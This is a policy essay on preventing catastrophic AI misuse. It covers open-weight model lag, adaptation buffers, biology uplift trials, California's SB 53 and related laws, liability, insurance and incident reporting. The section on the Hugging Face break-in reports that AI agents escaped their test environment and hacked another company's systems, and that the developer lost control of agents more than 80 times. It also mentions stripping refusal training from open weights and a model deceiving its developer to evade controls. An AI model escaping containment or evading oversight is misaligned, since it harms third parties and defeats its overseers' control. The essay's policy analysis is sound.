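Governments were able to take decades over DNA screening because building a virus stayed difficult. They may not have that long with AI. A new capability tends to appear first in a few expensive models whose owners can monitor how customers use them. Within months, models that nobody supervises can do much the same.

For most misuse of AI, late enforcement is a familiar problem. Fraud with cloned voices, fake nudes and AI-assisted extortion harm people in many separate cases. The early cases hurt their victims, but police and legislators also learn from them what is happening while the total harm is still small. Late enforcement would allow a lot of harm, as it did with robocalls, but society could recover from it.

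Help in making a pandemic pathogen is different because a single deliberate release of something like COVID-19, which has killed more than seven million people by official counts, could do more harm than decades of robocalls. The critical point is therefore the first day that someone willing to make and release such a pathogen is also able to, and whether misuse later becomes widespread hardly matters.

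Attacks on critical infrastructure fall somewhere in between. The Colonial Pipeline attack killed nobody, and a much worse attack is easy to imagine. But cyberattacks vary in size, so smaller ones will probably come first and give warning. Smaller attacks may not come before one that uses a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

### How a capability becomes cheap

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly AI performance gets cheaper. It counted the cost of running each model through an entire test, because newer models often cost less per word but write far more words while reasoning. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. The cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, so each advance was expensive at first and then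 became cheap.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives about the same rate in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In its example, the cost of a task falls tenfold each year, from $50,000 when a model first manages it to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. With a fivefold fall each year, the task would still cost $2,000 after two years. The decline may also slow. Developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and these copies do especially well on standard tests but tend to be less reliable elsewhere. Epoch AI earlier reported much faster falls, of 9 to 900 times a year, but now regards that as weak evidence because the estimate did not account for reasoning models.

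Price matters most for misuse that needs many offenders. A group planning to kill thousands of people could probably find $50,000, so for catastrophic misuse the loss of supervision matters more. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, monitor customers, ban them and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, explains that the company permanently loses those controls once the weights are public. People who have the weights can often also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

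### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before a given date a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on November 4. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Using Kimi through Moonshot costs half as much as using Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

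Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, including one for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with published questions from tests with secret ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight models trail by |
|---|---|---|
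| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
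| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests probably better measure how models handle new problems, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. None of these estimates covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other fields. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

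AISI's hacking tests include a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. One long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. But Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

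The gap between closed and open-weight models has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025, and it may change again. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. With a gap of 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

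Open-weight models of a given capability also get smaller over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a home computer's graphics card trail the best models by about a year at most.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, called the interval between a capability's appearance in the best models and its spread to widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that interval, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from such people by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards.

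Toner's argument depends on the difference between two policy targets. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to stop anyone from getting help with smallpox, it has to control a fixed level of capability, which becomes easier to reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land would be a suspect. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they were enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium.

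Toner therefore prefers to use the buffer to build defences. For biology, these include screening orders for dangerous materials, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner. For hacking, they include helping infrastructure operators rebuild their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that such adaptation should complement attempts to restrict what AI can do. Toner also favours lengthening the buffer by delaying wide release or forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

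How much of a buffer society can use depends on when people learn that it has begun. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous capability two months before it releases a closed model, and an open-weight model matches that capability four months after the release. Society has six months to prepare if the company announces its discovery at once, but only one month if outsiders have to discover the capability themselves and their tests take until three months after the release.

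Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. Even on the longest estimate in the table, ten months, it would have run out during 2026. Nobody is known to have used such help to carry out an attack since. The help may be less useful than Toner feared, or perhaps nobody has seriously tried.

### Can society use the time?

The main weakness of relying on buffers is that they are now very short. Toner wrote of lags of "months or years", but most current estimates are between three and ten months. By comparison, officials took a year and a half to write the U.S. government's November 2026 policy on DNA synthesis, which allows about eleven more months before it takes full effect. A buffer of three to ten months is useful for switching on existing defences but too short for designing a vaccine programme or replacing a power grid's control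 systems.

Toner concedes several further problems. Progress might be so fast that several threats arrive together. Someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Infrastructure companies may also find their security very hard to overhaul.

Some people hope that defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 for defence when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both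 points seem right for different defenders. A technology company can deploy a new tool quickly, but the Firefox result suggests that even a published fix can help attackers before it protects the public.

Governments had 17 years between the 1996 forecast of modern ransomware and the arrival of CryptoLocker, and they did little with that time. If officials respond mainly to vivid events, a few more months of warning may not help unless the warning is vivid or a law already obliges them to act on it.

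### Tests in place of experience

If the first case of misuse would be a catastrophe, governments need evidence of danger before it happens. The cheapest evidence to produce is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that benchmarks could help rule out a danger while models did worse than experts, but not once models did better. The higher scores didn't show that a novice could use the answers either (METR, 2026).

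Researchers have therefore compared novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared them on problems that people can solve at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial in a laboratory.

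| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Five laboratory tasks modelling the steps of building a virus |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Result with AI | 4.16 times as accurate as without it | 5.2 percent finished the three core tasks |
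| Result without AI | Baseline | 6.6 percent finished them |

In the computer study, novices with AI were between 2.63 and 6.87 times as accurate as the internet-only group, allowing for the margin of error. They also beat human experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

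The study has some weaknesses. A few participants found benchmark questions posted online, and some had evaluated AI models before, which an ordinary novice would not have done.

In the laboratory, the advantage nearly disappeared. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without it, but the difference just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

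Participants with AI and those without it both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The result surprised specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts for finishing the core tasks were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the results.

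They should not have lowered them very far, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it, by the researchers' calculation.

### What the studies leave out

The laboratory trial was easier in some ways than an attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or hide their work. They also worked on separate, partly simplified tasks and never had to combine them into one project. Someone who passed all five tasks would still be a long way from an attack.

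Other features could make the trial understate the danger. An attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, and might be a trained biologist or have help from one. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong, and future novices may use the models better. Newer models are also more capable. METR's researcher thinks trials with teams of experts are needed, but these are harder to run because experts are scarce and success in new research is harder to define.

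Another limitation is that the trial was slow. It took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. By then people could download a model about as capable overall as those in the trial. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released three weeks before the results, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while o3, one of the strongest models available when the trial began, scored 147. If the trial had found a serious danger, the warning would have come after the buffer had ended.

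METR's researcher proposes running such trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so it doesn't work for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

### Is a first-occurrence catastrophe likely?

Sceptics doubt that information was ever the main obstacle to biological attacks. Laboratory work depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Attackers also need materials and equipment, and suppliers control access to some of these. Very few people want to start a pandemic, which could kill them and everyone they care about. The Japanese cult that released nerve gas in 1995 had money and trained scientists, but it had tried for years to make biological weapons and failed.

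The laboratory trial supports the sceptics on tacit skill, at least for models from mid-2025. But it also counts against the strongest version of their case, that nobody can learn these skills without a teacher, because five people with at most two weeks of relevant experience finished the core tasks using only the internet. AI may also get better at teaching the skills. On an Epoch AI test of how well models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Assembling furniture is very different from cell culture, but both require judging practical work by eye.

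Control over materials is a better reason for optimism, but it depends on how well the controls work. That gives governments a reason to close the remaining gaps in DNA screening. Material controls are less reassuring about attacks on infrastructure, because a hacker needs only a computer and no laboratory skill.

Intent is the hardest of the three to judge. Biological attacks have been rare, but we can't tell how much of that is because few people want to commit one and how much because few people can. Suppose 100,000 people have the necessary skills and one person in ten million would use them to cause a pandemic. The expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, as in the trial, the danger grows by 40 percent but remains small. If AI instead gives ten million people the same skills, the expected number of attackers rises to one. These numbers are invented,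 and people who want mass death may be worse than average at patient laboratory work. But the example shows how both sides can accept the trial's result and still disagree about whether later models will give far more people the necessary skills.

Sceptics can also argue that a catastrophe would probably not come on the first attempt. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, there would be nine failures on average before the first success. Each failure could be a warning, but only if somebody noticed it. A failed experiment in a garage leaves no victims, and even Larry Wayne Harris's order for plague bacteria was discovered only because he made a phone call himself.

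The sceptics are probably right that AI had not made biological attacks easy for novices by mid-2025. Their case is weaker as a forecast, because it relies on obstacles that better models and more skilled users could reduce, and because the best laboratory evidence comes from models that are now well behind the most capable ones. A control that imposes little burden can be worthwhile even if the sceptics are mostly right, so the dispute matters most for controls that impose a large one.

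## Ways to act before the first AI catastrophe

A government or company can act before somebody misuses AI, while the harm is spreading, or afterward. Anderljung and Hazell call these stages the Misuse Chain in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023).

| Stage | Possible action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Limit what AI can do, who can use it, or the other things an offender needs | A DNA supplier refuses a dangerous order |
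| Harm | Stop the harm from spreading or make it less severe | A website removes a fake nude |
| Response | Punish the offender or change the rules | The FCC fines a robocaller |

Societies mostly rely on the last two stages. Anderljung and Hazell think this is usually sensible, because people who act later know more about what happened. For example, a criminal or a network's own security staff could ask how to break into the network. An AI company that refuses to answer hinders both, but the police can wait to see who commits a crime.

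Anderljung and Hazell would limit a capability when action at the later stages doesn't work well enough, the harm is large, and the limit leaves most legitimate use alone. A catastrophe meets the first two conditions almost by definition, so most of the argument is about the third. They suggest comparing the harm a restriction prevents with the legitimate value it destroys. Suppose an AI model for biology is worth $10 million a year to its legitimate users, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it to cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $100 million a year.

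| Restriction | Legitimate value lost | Expected harm prevented | Harm prevented per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that stops half of misuse and 5 percent of legitimate use | $0.5 million | $50 million | $100 |
| Total ban | $10 million | $100 million | $10 |

The filter does better on this measure, but the ban brings a larger net gain of $90 million, compared with $49.5 million for the filter. The measure therefore shows whether a restriction is worthwhile, but not which restriction is best. The result also depends on guesses, and neither restriction would be worthwhile if the model were worth $10 billion a year to legitimate users.

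A limit on capability can apply to something other than AI. Anderljung and Hazell think that checks on the companies that make chemicals probably do more to prevent attacks with new toxins than limits on toxin-design software. The same reasoning supports DNA screening.

### Duties that begin before anyone is hurt

A law can require AI developers to test their models and add safeguards when the tests reveal a dangerous capability. This addresses the salience explanation for late enforcement, because the duty applies whether or not anything has made the news. It also helps agencies with limited capacity, since developers do most of the testing.

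Current laws only partly work this way. They cover developers based on computing power and revenue, and California leaves each company to define which capabilities it considers dangerous.

| | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
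| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with a planned start in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10^25 operations | Test models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
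| Developers' own frameworks | The company that wrote the framework | Add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of capability | Voluntary, unless a law like SB 53 requires the company to follow it |

Neither California nor the European Commission seems to have fined anyone under these rules yet. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak framework and following it.

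*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence about the risks and letting officials check it. That purpose is sensible and fits the formal models, in which waiting is useful only if the government learns something in the meantime.

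The federal government may try to override these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to prevent states from regulating AI, and a Justice Department task force now targets California's laws, among others. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force in mid-November 2026.

The main objection to SB 53 is that it lets companies judge their own safety, partly because they helped to shape it. In 2024 the legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. Eight of California's members of Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 replaced it the next year. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that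 lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the new bill and that its liability provisions had been removed. The political economy explanation predicts this kind of industry influence, and capability duties do little to prevent it.

Supporters can reply that strengthening a weak law is easier than passing a new one. California is now considering strengthening its law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations, published that November, that the state set the safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under these recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

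None of this is law yet, and new California laws usually take effect the following January. According to Moses, an earlier start requires a two-thirds vote or another special procedure. Open-weight models could match today's best closed models before such a law took effect.

The thresholds will also become outdated. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold covering only the most advanced models today will soon cover many ordinary ones, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply. It may also miss new kinds of model. Developers found ways to improve reasoning through extra training after the main run, and several thresholds written before then would not have covered the resulting models. Ball would regulate the leading companies as a whole instead of particular models.

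That would avoid constant redefinition, but it would miss a small company that released a dangerous model. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Giving defenders access first

A company can also release a powerful model in stages, starting with people who are likely to use it for defence. Many AI companies already keep their language models on their own servers and filter the answers. Anderljung and Hazell propose stricter controls for software that designs drugs. The company would block any molecule above a set level of toxicity, but researchers working on antidotes could apply to see the blocked results. A record of who received which results could help the police stop an attack or trace the attacker.

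Developers could treat research results in a similar way. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers might withhold a discovery if publishing it would do enough harm. Suppose a company's AI found a weakness in a common encryption method, the kind that protects bank transfers and private messages. The company could first tell the government and the people who maintain the method, and publish the details only after the method had been replaced.

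Staged access mainly helps with agencies' lack of capacity. The company already controls the servers, so it can check customers, keep logs and cut people off without an agency having to find them first. Staged access also meets less resistance than a ban, because the company can keep selling a safer version. Anderljung and Hazell add that a company can judge users by their behaviour over time, which is fairer than refusing every suspicious question. A single question about a dangerous toxin may come from a student, but the company should look more closely at a user who asks fifty related questions.

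Sceptics object that restricted access doesn't last. In 2021 two researchers took drug-discovery software that avoided toxic molecules and changed it to look for them instead. Running on an ordinary laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within hours, including some it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. The researchers had built the software from public data and code, so no company could have stopped others from doing the same. Open-weight models raise this problem for general AI systems too.

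The reply is that a delay still gives defenders time to adapt, and fewer people can attack in the meantime. But replacing a common encryption method can take years, so a short delay may achieve much less in cryptography. Findings are also harder to control than models, because a company can withdraw a customer's access to a model but can't make people forget a mathematical method they have learned.

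Another objection to staged access is that a large bank can apply easily, while a small hospital or an independent researcher may struggle to prove that they deserve the same tools. Anderljung and Hazell warn that restricting academics' access makes it harder for society to examine powerful models. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help with this. But staged access is mostly voluntary, so a company can abandon it when a competitor offers everyone a stronger model.

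### Old laws and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was unauthorised action by AI rather than human misuse. The incident still shows how quickly a government can use existing law when AI does something new.

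OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, and California sued on November 16, about four months later. The state didn't rely on a new AI law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two much older kinds of law:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring.
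- **Public nuisance.** The state can ask a court to stop conduct that endangers the community. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI reportedly did not learn of the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. The company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

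California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones. The court hasn't decided the case.

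General laws covered the break-in, but SB 53, which California had passed for this kind of company, was less useful. The state said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory incident report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Using existing laws shortens the lag between a technology and the law that governs it. It also partly addresses the political economy problem, because it avoids a new fight with the industry in the legislature. It does less to address agencies' limited capacity. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A government with stronger inspection powers would depend less on what a company chooses to hand over.

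It also doesn't solve the salience problem. California sued after a widely publicised attack, and other states then joined the pressure on OpenAI, as described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs had sued OpenAI in June, before the break-in, also relying on consumer protection and public nuisance law. But that suit was over harm that had allegedly already happened to ChatGPT's users.

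Public nuisance suits are a partial exception to the rule that lawsuits come too late to prevent a catastrophe, because a court can order a company to stop dangerous conduct before the worst has happened. If California wins, the order could work like a preventive control on one company. But judges lack expertise in AI engineering, a case can take years, and other developers can learn little from the term "nuisance" about which tests they must run. An old law like this is probably most useful as a way to act while the legislature writes a more precise one.

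### Liability and compulsory insurance

The threat of lawsuits could also make developers more careful in advance. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of credit cards. American law caps a cardholder's losses from fraud at $50, so banks have money at stake and a reason to invest in security, even though someone else commits the fraud.

This works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The company in the earlier example owns only 100, so it skips a safeguard costing 5 that would remove a 1 percent chance of a harm of 10,000. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem.

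| Insurance the law requires | Fair premium without the safeguard | Does the safeguard save money? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | No |
| 500 | 5 | Break-even |
| 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 100 | Yes |

Insuring a tenth of the harm is enough to make the company buy the safeguard, as long as the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. The victims would still go mostly uncompensated, but a disaster would be less likely.

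Mandatory insurance addresses inattention to risks better than ordinary liability does, because developers must pay premiums before anything goes wrong. An insurer loses money if it ignores a real danger, even one that gets little public attention. Insurers could also carry out some of the inspections that understaffed agencies can't. No American state seems to require such insurance from AI developers, but nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together cover roughly $16 billion. The Fukushima accident in Japan cost far more than that, so even a mature scheme covers only part of the cost of a catastrophe.

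The strongest objection is that nobody knows how to price insurance against an event that has never happened. If the insurer in the example thought the chance of disaster was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, coverage of 1,000 would cost only 1, and the company would skip the safeguard again. Insurers may also refuse to cover a danger that could bankrupt them. A defender can reply that insurers don't need an exact probability to charge more for a company with poor security or to demand an outside audit. That is reasonable, but the system would then depend on how good the audits are.

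Ball proposes almost the reverse bargain. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Several bodies would compete so that society could find out which methods work. Moses explains that California has adopted a much weaker version, in which a voluntary audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a company's liability. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for approving auditors.

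Critics of Ball's plan can object that it gives up the threat of lawsuits, which is developers' main financial reason to prevent misuse. This matters most for fraud and other ordinary harms, where a developer could pay the damages. For a catastrophe, that threat was weak anyway, so exchanging it for enforceable safety standards might be worthwhile. Certifiers could also compete for customers by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but auditors paid by the companies they inspect have a mixed record in other industries.

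Any form of liability is hard to enforce against foreign developers. A court in California can fine OpenAI, but it would have much less power over a company in another country that releases an open-weight model and has no American assets.

### Preparing for a warning shot

If governments won't act on forecasts, they can at least prepare to act quickly after a smaller incident. This approach accepts the salience explanation and tries to use it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a research paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, that binding international rules on AI are nearly impossible now, but that a crisis could briefly change that.

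One proposal is to draft treaties in advance. A full draft of a treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration, existed years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, so negotiators didn't have to start from nothing when political support arrived. The proposal also calls for deciding in advance which events would trigger emergency powers, giving AI security institutes a formal role in a crisis, and having governments and companies agree on how to shut down a model or fix it quickly.

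Past disasters suggest that preparation matters, and that a warning can still achieve little.

| Event | What was already in place | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | An American regulator | Reforms in the United States, but no treaty |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | An international agency with experts and experience of drafting treaties | Two binding treaties within five months |
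| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Stricter rules for banks and a new international board |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre | British reforms, but little international change |
| COVID-19 | A World Health Organization (WHO) with no power to enforce its advice | A pandemic agreement that leaves key commitments missing or non-binding |

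COVID-19 killed far more people than all the other events combined, so the size of a disaster doesn't determine the response. Wilkinson and colleagues think reform is most likely when the cause is clear, the major powers all suffer, and trusted institutions already exist. These conditions are plausible, but they come from a few well-known cases, chosen partly because they differed so much.

An attack with an AI-designed pathogen might meet few of these conditions. People still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and investigators of an attack might never find out whether the attacker had used AI. Governments might also respond by speeding up AI development to find a vaccine. Similarly, the study of mass shootings found that the clearest change in law afterwards was looser gun control in Republican states.

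In the weeks before the recent Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored smaller warnings from its own agents. Governor Newsom ordered new safety plans 59 days after the break-in was disclosed, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Having an old bill to draw on probably saved time, which supports the case for preparation. But after more than four months, California had recommendations and a lawsuit but no stronger safety law.

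The response also focused on preventing a repeat of the incident, as responses to warning shots tend to do. Shutdown powers and limits on recursive self-improvement mainly address AI that escapes human control. They would do less to stop a person from secretly using an obedient model to make a weapon. The response wasn't wrong, since independent testing could help with both dangers.

### What companies have to report

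Officials need to receive warnings before they can act on them. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a State Assembly bill analysis. Deciding what counts as an incident is harder than requiring developers to report one.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that SB 53, California's law, and the EU AI Act mostly require incidents to be reported only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. A developer might see that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon but never see what that person does next. The duty to report could then arise only after an attack, or never.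 SB 53 has one clear exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

Gomez and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report a short list of events even if nobody has been hurt, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights and loss of control. Public health already works this way. Countries must notify the WHO of a single case of smallpox, because waiting for more cases would waste time they could use to contain it. The researchers would also group related incidents, since a series of small failures may reveal a danger that is not visible in any one of them.

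They tested their own criteria on ten incidents, asking which ones needed an international response. Five met the criteria for escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three were dismissed, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Dismissing that plot may have been right if it was local, but it shows that a rule made for one purpose could easily filter out a warning that matters for another.

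Broader reporting might produce more false alarms than officials can handle. Limiting it to a short list of incidents reduces that risk, but reporting would still conflict with lawsuits. California's case against OpenAI uses the company's own admissions and published reports, so other developers may decide to look less hard for failures or write less down. Aviation investigators deal with this problem by studying near misses without assigning blame. A state could similarly protect a company from penalties based on a prompt report while still punishing it for hiding an incident. This would make some lawsuits harder to win, but would probably be worthwhile if the reports revealed dangers early enough to prevent a catastrophe.

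### The case for restraint

Some critics think governments should resist most of these measures. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that people tend to greet a new technology with wonder, then fear it, then pass laws against it. The Catholic Church, for instance, first welcomed the printing press and later worried that it would spread dissent. On this view, laws against fraud, injury and other familiar wrongs can handle most new technology, and courts can adapt them case by case.

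The paper gives several reasons to distrust early rules. Legislators can't know how a technology will develop, so their rules may lock in a poor design. Large companies can influence the details of the rules and afford the paperwork. For example, after Mississippi passed a law requiring social media sites to check users' ages, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Both are small competitors to the major platforms.

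California's experience with AI partly supports this argument. General laws applied to the Hugging Face break-in, but the specialised reporting rule did not. Industry lobbying also influenced SB 53, though it seems to have weakened the law, not just made it more burdensome for small rivals. The law's revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, even if one of them builds something dangerous. Any rule that covers more of that danger will place a heavier burden on small companies, and vice versa.

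The danger of concentrated power deserves at least as much attention. Staged access lets a few companies decide who may use the strongest AI. An official who can order an immediate shutdown could threaten a company for political reasons, or spare one that had done the government a favour. Emergency powers are also easier to create than to give up. Ball is sceptical of a single government regulator for practical and political reasons, and prefers several private bodies under government oversight. Court review, published reasons and expiry dates would add protection, though they would slow the response in a real emergency.

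The argument for restraint is strongest for harms that start small. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, courts can hear the first complaints and develop a sensible rule while the damage is limited. The argument is much weaker for a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens, because courts would have no earlier cases from which to develop a rule.

Supporters and critics of early regulation disagree less about some particular controls than about regulation in general. Screening DNA orders affects little legitimate research, uses a known chokepoint and doesn't require anyone to predict how AI will develop. Mandatory reporting of a few serious events is also fairly cheap, and it produces evidence that would help courts and regulators. A licence for every advanced AI model would cost much more, and its value depends heavily on disputed forecasts. Critics have good reason to demand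 stronger evidence for a licence than for a reporting duty, but their arguments give much less reason to delay screening or reporting until after a catastrophe.
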